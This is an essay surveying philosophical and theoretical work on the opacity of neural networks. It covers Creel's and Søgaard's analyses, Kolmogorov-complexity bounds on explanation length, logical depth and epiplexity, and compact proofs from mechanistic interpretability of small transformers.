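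Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program follows, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. A person can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists using two standard software packages to compute the same function found errors in the code only when they compared the results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the detectors of a balloon-borne telescope, and nobody could discover that by reading the program. Climate models accumulate "kludges", patches that make the program work but have no basis in theory, until it is hard to say what algorithm the whole model follows.

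In Creel's view, deep networks lack functional transparency. A patient researcher could trace a photograph through a small network, neuron by neuron, and arrive at the right label, but still wouldn't know why the network gets such photographs right or how much each neuron contributed. Creel therefore rejects a suggestion in Humphreys's 2004 book that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. Speed is not the obstacle, since even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast to watch, and a programmer can read the log afterwards.

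Creel also points out that the theorems about what simple perceptrons can learn rarely apply to modern deep networks, which have many more layers and mix different kinds of neuron. The later guarantees by Lotfi and colleagues apply to large language models but cover only the models' error rates.

Creel nonetheless thinks Humphreys was premature in proposing that scientists stop insisting on transparency where they cannot have it, because partial transparency is often enough for the task. For example, a program called LIME can give doctors a rationale for a medical network's diagnosis. It runs the network on similar cases and fits a simple formula to the outputs. The doctor can then see which symptoms weighed most in this diagnosis, though the formula may be wrong for a very different patient.

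### How a network works and what it has learned

Greif takes up a distinction by the philosopher Florian Boge, as do Doboszewski and Elder. People may fail to understand how a network learns or what it has learned, and progress on one need not bring progress on the other.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's work on the information bottleneck, whatever its faults, was entirely about how networks learn. Their data were patterns of dots on a sphere, and it made no difference what the dots stood for. Particle physicists instead wanted to know what information a network was using to pick out collisions that produced a hypothetical new particle. Without examining the network's weights, they removed the information about the particle's mass from the data and measured how much worse the network did. For one version of the particle, the network could no longer tell the collisions apart. For another, it kept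 some of its ability until the physicists also removed a quantity related to the angles of the outgoing particles, after which it was guessing.

They could do so because they already had the concepts of mass and angle. Boge worries about discoveries for which nobody has the concept yet. A network that sorts unlabeled data might pick up a regularity that physics has no name for, and then physicists wouldn't know what to remove. Even if a complete theory of training explained how the network found the regularity, people might still be unable to say what it was.

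This is a good reason to doubt that a physics of training would be enough, but a weaker reason to expect permanent opacity, because scientists can form new concepts. Michael Faraday's idea of magnetic lines of force took about two decades to develop fully, but physicists made it part of a theory that students now learn.

Greif traces some of the opacity to computers in general. Each ball in a mechanical model of the solar system stands for a planet, but a computer's elementary operations don't stand for anything in particular, since the same few operations can model the weather, a chess game or an economy. If understanding a model requires knowing what its parts stand for in the world, even simple computer models start out opaque. In ordinary software, a programmer can remove much of this opacity by giving variables names such as "air pressure", but the variables produced by training have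 no names.

### Which features make networks opaque

Anders Søgaard considers five features of deep networks as possible sources of opacity (Doboszewski and Elder also summarise his account). The networks have unnamed variables, are very large, use continuous numbers, apply nonlinear functions such as thresholds, and learn incrementally from small batches of examples in a particular order. Like Stein and Raidl, he separates two problems. A network is inference-opaque if experts cannot tell by inspecting it why, in general, it turns its inputs into its outputs. It is training-opaque if they cannot tell how the data led to its weights.

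Søgaard tests each of the five features by adding it to a simple model that everyone finds clear and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. A short list of if-then questions is nonlinear but easy to follow. A threshold is no harder to understand than a tax that applies only above a certain income, and an internal variable that combines several inputs is no harder than mass, which combines volume and density. But nobody could take in a list of a million nested if-then questions. Only size is enough to make a model inference-opaque.

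A model can be large without being training-opaque. In some simple statistical models, each number is a frequency in the data, and anyone can recalculate it, however many numbers there are. The order of the training examples matters much more than size. A network with only two weights may end up with different values if it is trained on the same examples in a different order, and developers often keep no record of the order. So only incremental learning passes this second test, and not always, because some incremental methods reach the same result in any order.

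If Søgaard is right, many popular ways of simplifying a network, such as rounding its numbers or replacing its curves with straight lines, won't make it understandable if it stays the same size. Researchers can sometimes delete 95% of a network's weights with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000. Someone who wants to understand the network needs a much shorter description, and theorems about the length of explanations are directly relevant to whether one exists.

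Søgaard admits he hasn't proved that size is the only source of inference-opacity, only that he has found no small inference-opaque model in the literature. Work on computational irreducibility, which concerns processes whose outcome nobody can find without running them, suggests that some short programs might be inference-opaque too. He also seems too hopeful about training. He thinks a full training history would make the origin of the weights accessible, but grokking has puzzled researchers who had such a history.

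Duede and Davey see nothing mysterious in training, since students in a first course on machine learning often write the algorithm themselves. They consider the trained model opaque. They disagree with Søgaard less than it seems, because they are talking about the training procedure, while Søgaard is talking about what the procedure did to particular weights in a particular run. Someone can know the procedure thoroughly and still not know why a run produced the weights it did.

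*The Opacity of Descent*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that researchers cannot foresee what kind of solution gradient descent will find, even though they choose the architecture and loss function for reasons they can state. They cannot understand which features the network has learned until after training. The paper calls this "essential opacity" and connects it with grokking and with the rise in curvature during training.

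That claim is too sweeping if it covers everything about the outcome, as the scaling laws and the exact solutions for linear networks show. It is more convincing if it means only that people can say little beforehand about the features of a large network. This kind of opacity would not stop people from explaining finished systems, because they can still understand a system after it has been trained. The paper proposes using parameterisations based on feature learning. µP, the recipe for setting learning rates, is one of these, so the proposed remedy comes from the same mathematical programme that optimists rely on.

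### Better tools and AI assistants

If opacity is relative to a knower, better equipment may reduce it. Nobody can see bacteria with the naked eye, but biologists know a great deal about them. An AI assistant might read billions of weights and report the few facts that matter.

Humphreys distinguished science in which people work with machines from fully automated science, where the limits of human minds would no longer matter. His distinction allows that a network might one day be transparent to another AI and still be opaque to every person. People would then have to trust the other AI's account. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, objects that machines for checking AI will be opaque as well. He expects skilled human judgement to become more valuable as a result.

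In mathematics, this regress can be stopped by attaching a proof-checker to the network, as Duede and Davey propose. The network's proof may be too long for anyone to read, but mathematicians understand the program that checks each step. They can therefore know that the theorem is true, though they still don't know how the network found the proof.

Few statements about a network come with a proof that a simple program could check, but people can still test many of them. If an assistant reports that a bank's network rejects any application with no postcode, a clerk can delete the postcode from some good applications and see whether the network rejects them, without following the assistant's reasoning. A report that the network will never behave badly in an unfamiliar situation is much harder to test, so an assistant would reduce opacity more for some questions than for others.

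### Are human experts any clearer?

Human experts are opaque too, since nobody can survey a doctor's neurons. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) argued that organisations will become more opaque as they build language models into their work. Kenny Easwaran replied in the comments that much of this opacity is the same kind people already accept when they rely on human experts. Schliesser agreed, and had written in the earlier essay that human minds are often opaque to each other and even to themselves.

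Søgaard goes further and argues that people are more opaque than neural networks. He imagines a doctor whose patients with sleep apnoea have all, by chance, had bushy eyebrows. When a new patient with bushy eyebrows complains of poor breathing at night, the doctor diagnoses sleep apnoea. She may not know whether the eyebrows influenced her, and nobody can rerun her decision with the eyebrows removed, whereas someone with access to a diagnostic network could run that test.

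Other readers of Schliesser's post resisted the comparison. One pointed out that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy did something, but no known auditor can work out how a language model arrived at an output. Another noted that people are far more familiar with other people than with AI, and that many users expect to do without anything like peer review. A third was more optimistic, because the written reasoning of some models often shows why they gave a strange answer, though this isn't guaranteed. Schliesser did not rule out that models would become easier to audit.

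His own main worry was about learning from failure. After an air crash, investigators use the flight recorder and the wreckage to work backwards to the cause, and he sees no equivalent for language models. He is only half right, because a developer can record a model's run in full and repeat it exactly, which no crash investigator can do with a flight. But developers lack a way to interpret the recording.

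The comparison with experts leaves networks just as opaque, but it weakens the inference from "nobody can follow how it works" to "it must be something greater than us", since nobody can follow how an ordinary family doctor works either.

### Understanding the world through an opaque network

Opacity would also matter less if scientists could learn about the world from networks they can't survey. The philosopher Emily Sullivan holds that they can, and that a model need not be simple or transparent to help people understand a phenomenon. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart is more guarded. He discusses a group of 32 networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their builders used almost no scientific knowledge of the weather.

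Suppose such a network correctly predicts a storm. To understand why the storm happened, a scientist needs a correct explanation, a good reason to accept it and the ability to reason with it, for instance about what would have happened if the air had been drier. The network's weights may contain an explanation, but Beisbart argues that the scientist typically can't tell whether they do.

An apparent counterexample is a network that learned Newton's law of gravitation from the orbits of the planets. Beisbart replies that the researchers could get an explanation from the network because they had supplied much of it themselves, by building in Newton's second and third laws. He accepts, however, that scientists can use networks to find explanatory clues as part of a fuller investigation.

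Doboszewski and Elder reach a similar conclusion about images of black holes. They argue that astronomers can establish that an opaque network is reliable if they can check its results independently by other methods. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, they think opaque simulations of the hot plasma around it are a more serious problem. Astronomers would also use these simulations to train some of the networks. Whether such reliability is enough for trust is a separate question. In all these cases scientists may learn about storms or black holes, but the network remains as opaque as before.

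### What would count against the view

No person can follow every operation in a large network, because there are too many. But the same is true of an ordinary weather simulation, and few people find those uncanny. The claim that opacity remains whatever is proved is more interesting if it means that people have no shorter way to learn what they need to know about the network, and that could turn out to be false.

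Suppose researchers wrote an account of a capable language model that a specialist could master in a few years. The specialist could then predict how the model would respond to difficult prompts chosen by other people, and where it would go wrong, without running it or consulting another AI. If people without the account could not do this, it would be hard to keep calling the model essentially opaque. Humphreys's definition requires knowledge only of the relevant elements, and the account would have shown that most of the model's billions of numbers were not relevant to these predictions. Describing one circuit or forecasting the model's average loss would not be enough to show this. To refute *The Opacity of Descent*, researchers would have to predict before training which features a large network would develop.

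Researchers found the algorithm that the networks learned for clock arithmetic, and other people can learn it, so training alone doesn't put a network beyond human understanding. A defender of opacity can reasonably answer that those networks are tiny, but then the case for opacity depends on whether large networks also have descriptions short enough for a person to learn.

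## How short a faithful explanation can be

A person can learn a description of a network only if it is short enough to read. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a network that decides on mortgages from a hundred facts about each applicant. If the bank gives a rejected applicant all hundred facts and all the weights, the explanation is accurate but useless. If the bank mentions only the two most important facts, the applicant can follow the explanation, but it leaves out the other 98, which also contributed to the decision. Yampolskiy compares explaining to lossless compression, such as zipping a file, and points out that no method can shorten every file.

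Some files can't be compressed, but many can, and Yampolskiy doesn't show that the decisions of a capable AI system can't be. Suzuki and Wang's inequality gives a better argument because it connects the length of an explanation to how well the system performs.

### Turning an explanation into a program

For a question x with right answer y, the inequality is

−log₂ Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c.

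Q(y | x) is the probability that the system gives the right answer y to question x, so the first term is the log perplexity. The explanation e is a completely faithful account of how the system responds to x. It has |e| characters, each of which takes up to L bits to store, and L is 7 for plain English text. C(y | x) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that turns the question into the right answer. The constant c is the same for every system, question and answer.

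The proof uses the explanation to build a program for the right answer:

1. Because the explanation is completely faithful, a fixed rule can turn it into the probability of every possible answer.
2. These probabilities provide a code. Divide a line running from 0 to 1 among the possible answers, so that each gets a stretch as long as its probability. A point inside a stretch then identifies the answer. The shorter the stretch, the more binary digits it takes to write down such a point: about as many as the log perplexity of the answer, plus at most four for rounding.
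3. A computer that has the question, the explanation and the code can work out the probabilities, divide up the line in the same way and see which answer the code points to.
4. The explanation and the code, together with a fixed decoder, are therefore a program for the right answer. Their total length can't be less than that of the shortest such program.

The logarithmic term in the inequality accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the code begins. The constant c covers the decoder and the rule for reading explanations.

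A richer alphabet doesn't help. A text in Chinese has fewer characters than its English translation, but each character takes more bits to encode and more effort to learn. Explaining the inside of the network instead of its outputs doesn't help either, because Suzuki and Wang's proof still works when the internal values are counted as part of the output.

### One answer and a million answers

Suzuki and Wang give no numerical examples of the inequality, so the figures here are made up, and they leave out c. Suppose the shortest program for the right answer is 2,000 bits long and the model finds that answer 50 bits surprising. The explanation and the logarithmic term must supply the other 1,950 bits. The logarithmic term supplies about 22 of them, and the explanation can supply the rest in about 275 characters, which is only two or three sentences.

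For a single answer, the bound can never be much higher than the length of the answer, because a program can always just print it. Here the answer would fill about 286 characters if it were plain text with no redundancy. A nearly faithful explanation of a confident model could quote the answer and add that the model will almost certainly give it. The constant in the inequality also has to cover a decoder, which would probably take more than 2,000 bits in an ordinary programming language, so the inequality may guarantee nothing for one short answer.

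The bound is much higher when one explanation has to cover many answers. Suppose a model can answer a million unrelated factual questions. Each answer takes 20 bits to specify, enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. The model gives each right answer a probability of 1/2, so each carries 1 bit of surprise. Applied to one question at a time, the inequality requires at most 19 bits of explanation, or three characters. But we can also treat the million questions as one long question with one long answer. That answer takes 20 million bits, and the surprise accounts for only one million of them. The explanation must supply the other 19 million bits, which is about 2.7 million characters, or 450,000 words at six characters per word, including the space.

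A person could read that in about 32 hours at 238 words per minute, the average speed for nonfiction that Suzuki and Wang cite. Remembering it would be far harder. The record they cite for memorising digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits, and this explanation would be about eighty times as long. They calculate that someone reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits in a year, so reading out the weights of a real network with 7 billion weights, stored at only 4 bits each, would take seven years.

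The theorem doesn't determine where the shortest completely faithful explanation of such a model would fall between these two lengths. It could be much longer than the minimum, because it would also have to reproduce the exact probability of every wrong answer.

The 450,000 words in this example would be a list of facts, and length alone doesn't make an encyclopaedia mysterious. If a researcher wrote twenty pages on how the model stores and retrieves facts and attached the list as an appendix, most people would probably say they understood the model, even though the whole document was as long as the theorem requires. A reader who already owned the encyclopaedia wouldn't need the appendix, because the explanation could refer to it. This is consistent with the theorem, since the rule for reading explanations would then contain the encyclopaedia and the constant c would have to allow for its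 length. The inequality sets a minimum for the combined length of the explanation and the background knowledge it relies on, but it doesn't show that the part people want to understand is long.

### Which tasks need long explanations

Complicated answers don't always require a long explanation. Almost certainly, no short program can produce a given record of 2,000 fair coin tosses, but even the best predictor has a surprisal of 2,000 bits on it, so the explanation doesn't have to supply any of those bits. "It gives heads and tails equal chances every time" explains this predictor completely. The inequality requires a long explanation only if no short program can produce the right answers and the model's surprisal on them is still low, as with memorised facts. Suzuki and Wang's own example is a world in which the right answer is always the same long, patternless string.

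We don't know how far human language is like this. If a short program could give good answers to everything people ask, the inequality would allow a short explanation of a good language model. Suzuki and Wang doubt such a program exists, because nobody could generate good text by computer until very large models were built. They present this as a hypothesis and concede that no calculation can confirm it. I think the history is weaker evidence than it looks, because people were searching for programs that run in a reasonable time, and Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time.

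### Simpler explanations have to be wrong somewhere

Many useful explanations are only approximately right. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) studies how an explanation's error depends on its length. Rao treats an AI system and its explanation as two functions from inputs to outputs. The explanation counts as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity is below some threshold. Its error is the average or worst-case difference between the two functions' outputs.

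Under Rao's complexity gap theorem, any explanation significantly simpler than the system must give a different output for at least one input. This is because two functions that agree on every input are the same function and have the same shortest program. By the same reasoning, a perfect explanation must be exactly as complex as the system. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions. Neither measures how often or how badly a simpler explanation goes wrong, since a single disagreement in a trillion cases would satisfy the theorem.

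Rao makes a stronger claim about random functions: for almost every random yes/no function, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong as stated. With a million inputs, an explanation could list the outputs for 600,000 and answer "no" for the rest. It would be 40% shorter than the table but wrong on only about half of the remaining 400,000, or 20% of all inputs. Rao's counting argument does work for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table. But trained networks aren't random functions, so even the corrected result doesn't apply to them directly.

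Rao also argues that explanations grow exponentially with the number of inputs. You can approximate a smooth function, one whose output can't change faster than some fixed rate, by dividing the space of inputs into small cells and recording one output for each. If every input runs from 0 to 1, the rate is at most 1 and the explanation may be off by up to 0.1, then a function of one input needs 5 cells, one of two inputs needs 64, and one of ten inputs needs about a trillion.

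But this only shows that a trillion cells are enough. A network that averages a thousand inputs is also smooth, and "it takes the average" explains it. Rao also gives a lower bound, but it grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, and it can't hold for every smooth function, because a function that always outputs zero is smooth and needs almost no description. Some smooth functions do need enormous descriptions. If each of a trillion cells can have either a small bump or a small dip, there are 2 to the power of a trillion such functions, and most of them take about a trillion bits to describe. The theorems don't show whether trained networks are more like these functions or like the average. Rao notes that real data often vary in far fewer ways than the number of inputs suggests. If a thousand measurements effectively vary in only ten ways, the number of cells grows as it would for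 ten inputs.

An explanation of an individual decision, or local explanation, never has to be longer than a global one, because an explanation that is accurate for every input is also accurate for the inputs close to a particular case. This, too, follows from the definitions. Rao then claims that the length of a local explanation grows only logarithmically with the size of the neighbourhood it covers. This is sound for a small enough neighbourhood, because the output hardly changes and a single number describes it. For a larger one, Rao splits the neighbourhood into small regions and describes a program that returns the right value for each, but doesn't count the bits needed to store those values in the program.

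Even a sound local explanation can be uninformative. The rejected mortgage applicant would learn only that the bank would also reject anyone with almost identical details.

Rao's best-known claim is a theorem that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error in those explanations all at once. Regulators would have to restrict the systems, tolerate errors or give up on human understanding. The proof starts from the complexity gap. A sufficiently complex system exceeds what people can take in, so any explanation they can understand has some error. Rao then asserts that this error is no longer negligible for complex enough systems, but that doesn't follow from the existence of some error.

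A construction by Suzuki and Wang provides a counterexample, although they use it for a different purpose. They start with a simple table of probabilities and move a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another whose name is long and patternless. The new table can be as complex as they like, since anyone who had it could recover the name, but its predictions are almost identical to those of the simple table. If the complex table is the AI system and the simple one is the explanation, the explanation is far shorter than the system and its error is negligible. A regulator would therefore need to know whether a system's complexity lies in details that hardly matter.

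### A short description of a superhuman player

The theorem about regulation also assumes that very capable systems are complex. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for playing chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, is a good reason to doubt this. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that it learned only from the rules and from playing against itself, without any human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, yet the resulting networks are large and play at a superhuman level.

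In principle, the rules of Go, the training code and a random seed, which is the number from which a computer generates all its "random" choices, specify the finished network exactly. The code would also have to fix the order in which the processors do their arithmetic, since rounding can otherwise change the result. Anyone with enough computing power could then rerun the training and get the same weights.

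This recipe meets Suzuki and Wang's definition of a completely faithful explanation, because running it recovers every output and the definition sets no time limit. It is also much shorter than the weights, which their theorem allows. A short program could find the best move in any Go position by checking every possible continuation to the end of the game, although it would never finish in practice. The right answers therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity, so the theorem's bound on the explanation is low too.

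But a Go player who wants to know why the network prefers one move to another will learn nothing from the recipe. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that an explanation can be short without being understandable. José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague had made the same point in a passage Yampolskiy quotes: Kolmogorov complexity "measures the amount of information but not the complexity to understand them".

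Language models have a much longer recipe than AlphaZero because theirs includes a huge collection of text, but they may still share part of its problem. Their weights could hold both facts from the text and the results of long computation during training, and a short description might specify those results without making them any clearer.

A short description might also exist without anyone being able to find it. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short seed into a long string of digits, and cryptographers believe that no feasible program can distinguish the output of a good one from random digits. If someone filled a network's weights with such a string and threw away the seed, the generator and seed would still be a short description of the weights that runs quickly, but a researcher who had only the weights would see noise.

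### Measures that count computing time

The AlphaZero recipe seems unsatisfying partly because using it takes so much computation. In the 1980s, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that accounts for this, called logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. He wanted to distinguish systems that are merely capable of complex behaviour from those in which it has occurred. For example, a new laptop with an empty disk can simulate almost anything but hasn't yet done so.

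If a network the size of AlphaZero's has all its weights set to zero, a short program can print them quickly. If the weights come from coin tosses, their shortest description is about as long as the weights themselves, but the program only has to copy them out, which is also quick. Both networks are shallow. AlphaZero's trained network has a short description that, as far as anyone knows, takes an enormous amount of computation to turn into the weights, so it appears to be deep. The random network ranks highest by Kolmogorov complexity and the trained one by logical depth, which is closer to most people's idea of complexity. Complexity Explorer, a teaching site run by the Santa Fe Institute, describes deep objects as containing evidence of a "nontrivial causal history".

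The main objection to logical depth is that nobody can calculate it in general, because nobody can calculate an object's shortest description. Even for AlphaZero, a researcher can't rule out that an equally short program produces the same weights in a second. Depth also measures the work that went into making an object, which may differ from the work a person must do to understand it.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that researchers can estimate. They consider an observer who has limited computing time and wants to describe some data as briefly as possible. From the programs that run within the limit, the observer chooses the one that minimizes the program's length plus the surprise that remains when it predicts the data. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". The remaining surprise is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random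 to this observer.

The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules, shows the difference a time limit makes. An observer with unlimited time needs only the rules, because it can simulate every cell. An observer with less time does better by learning the larger patterns that emerge, such as gliders, which are small shapes that travel across the grid. That observer ends up with a longer program than the one that generated the data. Similarly, AlphaZero could acquire a great deal of structure from a game with short rules because it couldn't search every continuation.

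The area between a network's loss curve and its final loss gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. The earlier figure for the Pythia models was calculated the same way. For example, if the loss falls steadily from 10 bits per token to 2 over a million tokens and then stays there, the area is half of 8 times a million, or 4 million bits. The area is zero for coin tosses, because the loss never falls, and tiny for data that repeat one sentence, because the loss drops almost at once. Finzi and colleagues also give a more rigorous method, which trains one network to imitate another.

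Epiplexity helps explain why a superhuman Go network can be large even though its recipe is short. Its main weakness as a measure of understandability is that it depends on the observer and isn't tied to any task, as Finzi and colleagues themselves emphasise. The observer in the definition is a program with a time limit, not a person. Four million bits of structure might be easy to study in separate, well-labelled parts but hopeless if every part depended on every other.

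### Could there be no shortcut?

There may be no readable account of a large network. Stephen Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* argues for something close to this. The argument rests on computational irreducibility, Wolfram's term for processes whose outcome nobody can learn faster than by running them step by step. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to n is reducible, because a formula gives the total without doing each addition.

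Wolfram built systems much simpler than neural networks to see what training does. In one, each cell of a grid is black or white and follows one of two simple rules. The arrangement of rules corresponds to a neural network's weights. Each training step changes the rule at one random position and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. The goal was a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps and then dies out. Training easily found such patterns, and different runs found different ones. Most showed no recognisable mechanism, only complicated behaviour that happened to stop at the right moment. Wolfram could construct a simple solution by hand, with a single copy of one rule in the right place, but training normally missed it.

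A larger version learned to compute a simple mathematical function after 50,000 random changes, again without any mechanism Wolfram could identify. He concludes that training finds a computation that "just happens to achieve the right results", and that we shouldn't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does. People may still find pockets of reducibility, where a shortcut exists.

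The experiments make this plausible but don't prove it. A system can look patternless and still have a simple mechanism, as networks trained on clock arithmetic looked patternless until researchers found their algorithm. Random changes to a grid may also lead to messier solutions than gradient descent, which tends to find simple functions first. Nobody has proved that any large trained network is irreducible. Irreducibility would rule out an exact shortcut, but not necessarily a good approximate one. Weather forecasters can predict that January will be colder than July without predicting every gust. Wolfram's pockets of reducibility might cover a small part of a language model's behaviour or most of what people want to know about it.

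### Approximate explanations with a time limit

In practice, people can usually accept a slightly wrong explanation, but they need one they can use in a reasonable time. The existing theorems don't account for these two factors, which Suzuki and Wang list as future work.

Much of their proof would still hold under a time limit. Suppose an explanation lets a computer quickly compute the probability of each next token. The computer can then decode an answer from its code token by token, so the explanation and the code together form a fast program for the right answer. Apart from small corrections, together they can't be shorter than the shortest fast program. For Go, that program may be much longer than the shortest program of any speed. AlphaZero's training recipe would no longer count as an explanation, because it takes too long to run.

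It is hard to prove that no short, fast program gives the right answers, because mathematicians have few ways to prove that something can't be computed quickly. The security of pseudorandom generators depends on a claim of this type, which is still a conjecture.

If some error is allowed, how short an explanation can be depends on what it is supposed to predict. Rao draws on rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that engineers use to work out how far they can compress a picture or a sound if they accept some loss of quality. A photograph can lose most of its bits and still look fine, but an explanation that covered only 90% of the million unrelated facts would need about 17 million bits, because knowing most of the facts doesn't help to predict the rest.

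But an auditor may only need to predict when the model will be wrong, not what it will answer. If the model is nearly always right about facts that appear at least five times in its training text and nearly always wrong about the others, that one-sentence rule, together with a way to count appearances, predicts most of its errors. Predicting its answers would still take a book-length explanation.

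A theorem that could decide the dispute would therefore have to specify a purpose, an acceptable error rate and a time limit. Suppose someone proved that an explanation must be longer than a million pages for a laptop to use it to predict 95% of a medical model's serious mistakes, in under a minute each. That would strongly support people who expect opacity to last, at least for medical mistakes. A hundred-page explanation that allowed the same predictions would refute them on that point. Theorists haven't proved such a bound for any large network, so for now the best evidence comes from researchers who have tried to write such explanations.

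## How far exact accounts of real networks have got

For some very small networks, researchers have written explanations that state a purpose, an error and the amount of computing each explanation needs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They worked out how the networks do this and used it to prove how often the networks are right.

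### Proving that a network picks the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, each with about 8,300 weights, from different random starting weights. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of inputs.

Transformers use a step called attention to pass information between positions in the input. Each position gets a share of the attention, and the network averages the information from all positions, weighted by those shares. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. If the input contains a 40 and three 20s, practically all the attention goes to the 40, and the network copies what it attends to into its answer. If the input is 39, 39, 39, 40, the 40 gets only about 53% of the attention, because it competes with three 39s.

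"Attend to the largest number and copy it" is easy to follow, but we can't tell from it how often the network succeeds. The most direct way to prove the exact accuracy is to run the network on every possible input, which requires no knowledge of the mechanism. There are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, and Gross and colleagues estimate that running them all takes roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations. For lists of eight numbers, however, the same proof would require running about 280 trillion inputs.

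Someone who knows the mechanism can skip most of the inputs. These networks give their answer at the last position, so the last number in the list matters as well as the largest. For example, the network must get the list 5, 20, 40, 31 right if it gets certain simpler lists right, such as 5, 5, 40, 31 and 20, 20, 40, 31, because attention produces a weighted average. The simpler lists have the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number. A proof that checks only such lists takes about 34 million operations, about four million times fewer than before. Its guarantee is weaker, at 95.3%, because it assumes the least favourable order of the numbers and counts a list as wrong if the network fails on any of the simpler versions.

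The shortest useful proofs take only about two million operations. They treat parts of the network separately and assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. The resulting guarantee can be far too low when two parts depend on the same thing. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y to within 0.1, where y is either 0 or 10. Their total can never fall below −0.1. But the worst case is 0 for the first part and −10.1 for the second, so a proof that adds the two worst cases gives a lower bound of −10.1. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the predictable share of one part's contribution into the other before taking the worst cases. In one of the short proofs, this raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

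They compared 102 proof strategies. They measured how much understanding a strategy used by counting the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the explanation was right. Running every input left about a billion such numbers, the proof based on simpler lists left about 16,000, and the shortest proofs left between 4,000 and 8,000. Shorter proofs therefore relied on more understanding. Among short proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can use this to grade any account of a network's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity, however they arrived at it.

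This gives "understanding" a measurable meaning, at least for tiny networks. The length of these proofs, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, includes the time it takes to compute them. But Gross and colleagues concede that they learned nothing substantially new about the networks from the proofs, and they found no computationally efficient way to verify the copying step.

Gross and colleagues also ran into an obstacle that matters more for larger networks. The attention shares come from multiplying four matrices together, and each matrix is dominated by a single strong pattern. Keeping only that pattern in each matrix hardly changes the product. A proof, however, has to allow for the worst way in which the four small leftovers could combine. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee is worthless. They suspect that in many cases there is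 no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, someone could correctly explain everything important in a network and still be able to prove almost nothing about it.

### From four numbers to short stories

Researchers have since applied the method to networks that learned group operations, a family of tasks that includes clock arithmetic. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a more detailed explanation of those networks gave a tighter guarantee with a proof of the same length. But researchers had to write a new proof by hand for every network and task.

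The 2026 paper tries to remove this bottleneck with a crosscoder, a second network that rewrites the original network's internal values, at many layers at once, as a combination of a few features from one long list. A general method for turning crosscoders into proofs would work for any model that has a crosscoder. The researchers tried this approach on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple, coherent stories in English.

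Their recipe follows the error from one layer to the next:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error at that layer,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. To take made-up figures, if K is 3 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers is about 295. The true error may be tiny, but the proof can't rule out the larger one.

Part of the new error arises because features interact. Suppose feature A adds 3 to a neuron's input, feature B subtracts 2, and the neuron replaces negative inputs with zero. Alone, A produces 3 and B produces 0. Together they produce 1, but adding their separate effects gives 3. A proof is simpler if one feature dominates each neuron at any moment. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature made up 30% of the total on average. The researchers trained crosscoders in which it made up 60%, with almost no loss of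 accuracy. However, they obtained useful guarantees only for single layers of neurons, not for the whole story-writing model.

Another approach is to verify how closely the readable substitute matches the original. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for GPT-2. They considered every version of a sentence that swapping words for synonyms could produce, and proved a limit on how large the gap between a layer and its substitute could be. The limit grew in later layers, to a size that they think arguably rules out a meaningful interpretation. This growth wasn't just the result of overestimates, because deliberate searches for bad inputs also found larger gaps in later layers. Retraining one substitute to suit the verifier lowered its proven limit by about 90%. But current verifiers can't track a set of inputs through the whole of GPT-2, so Ladner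 and Althoff had to treat each layer separately.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, do something similar for attention. They take an observation about one input, such as which words get the most attention, and certify that it holds for all inputs within a stated distance of that input. These results are local, so an auditor learns that an explanation survives small changes to a sentence, but not how the model will treat a different sentence.

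### Estimating an average without running the network

Worst-case reasoning is often too cautious. If a hundred errors are each either +1 or −1, their sum could be as large as 100, but if they are independent, it is typically about 10 in size. Gross and colleagues suggested that researchers might get further by giving up guarantees and estimating the typical case. The Alignment Research Center, which had funded their project, has taken this approach.

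In May 2026 the centre's Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which addresses how to find a network's average output over random inputs, given its weights. The usual method is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs. This is slow, because ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many runs.

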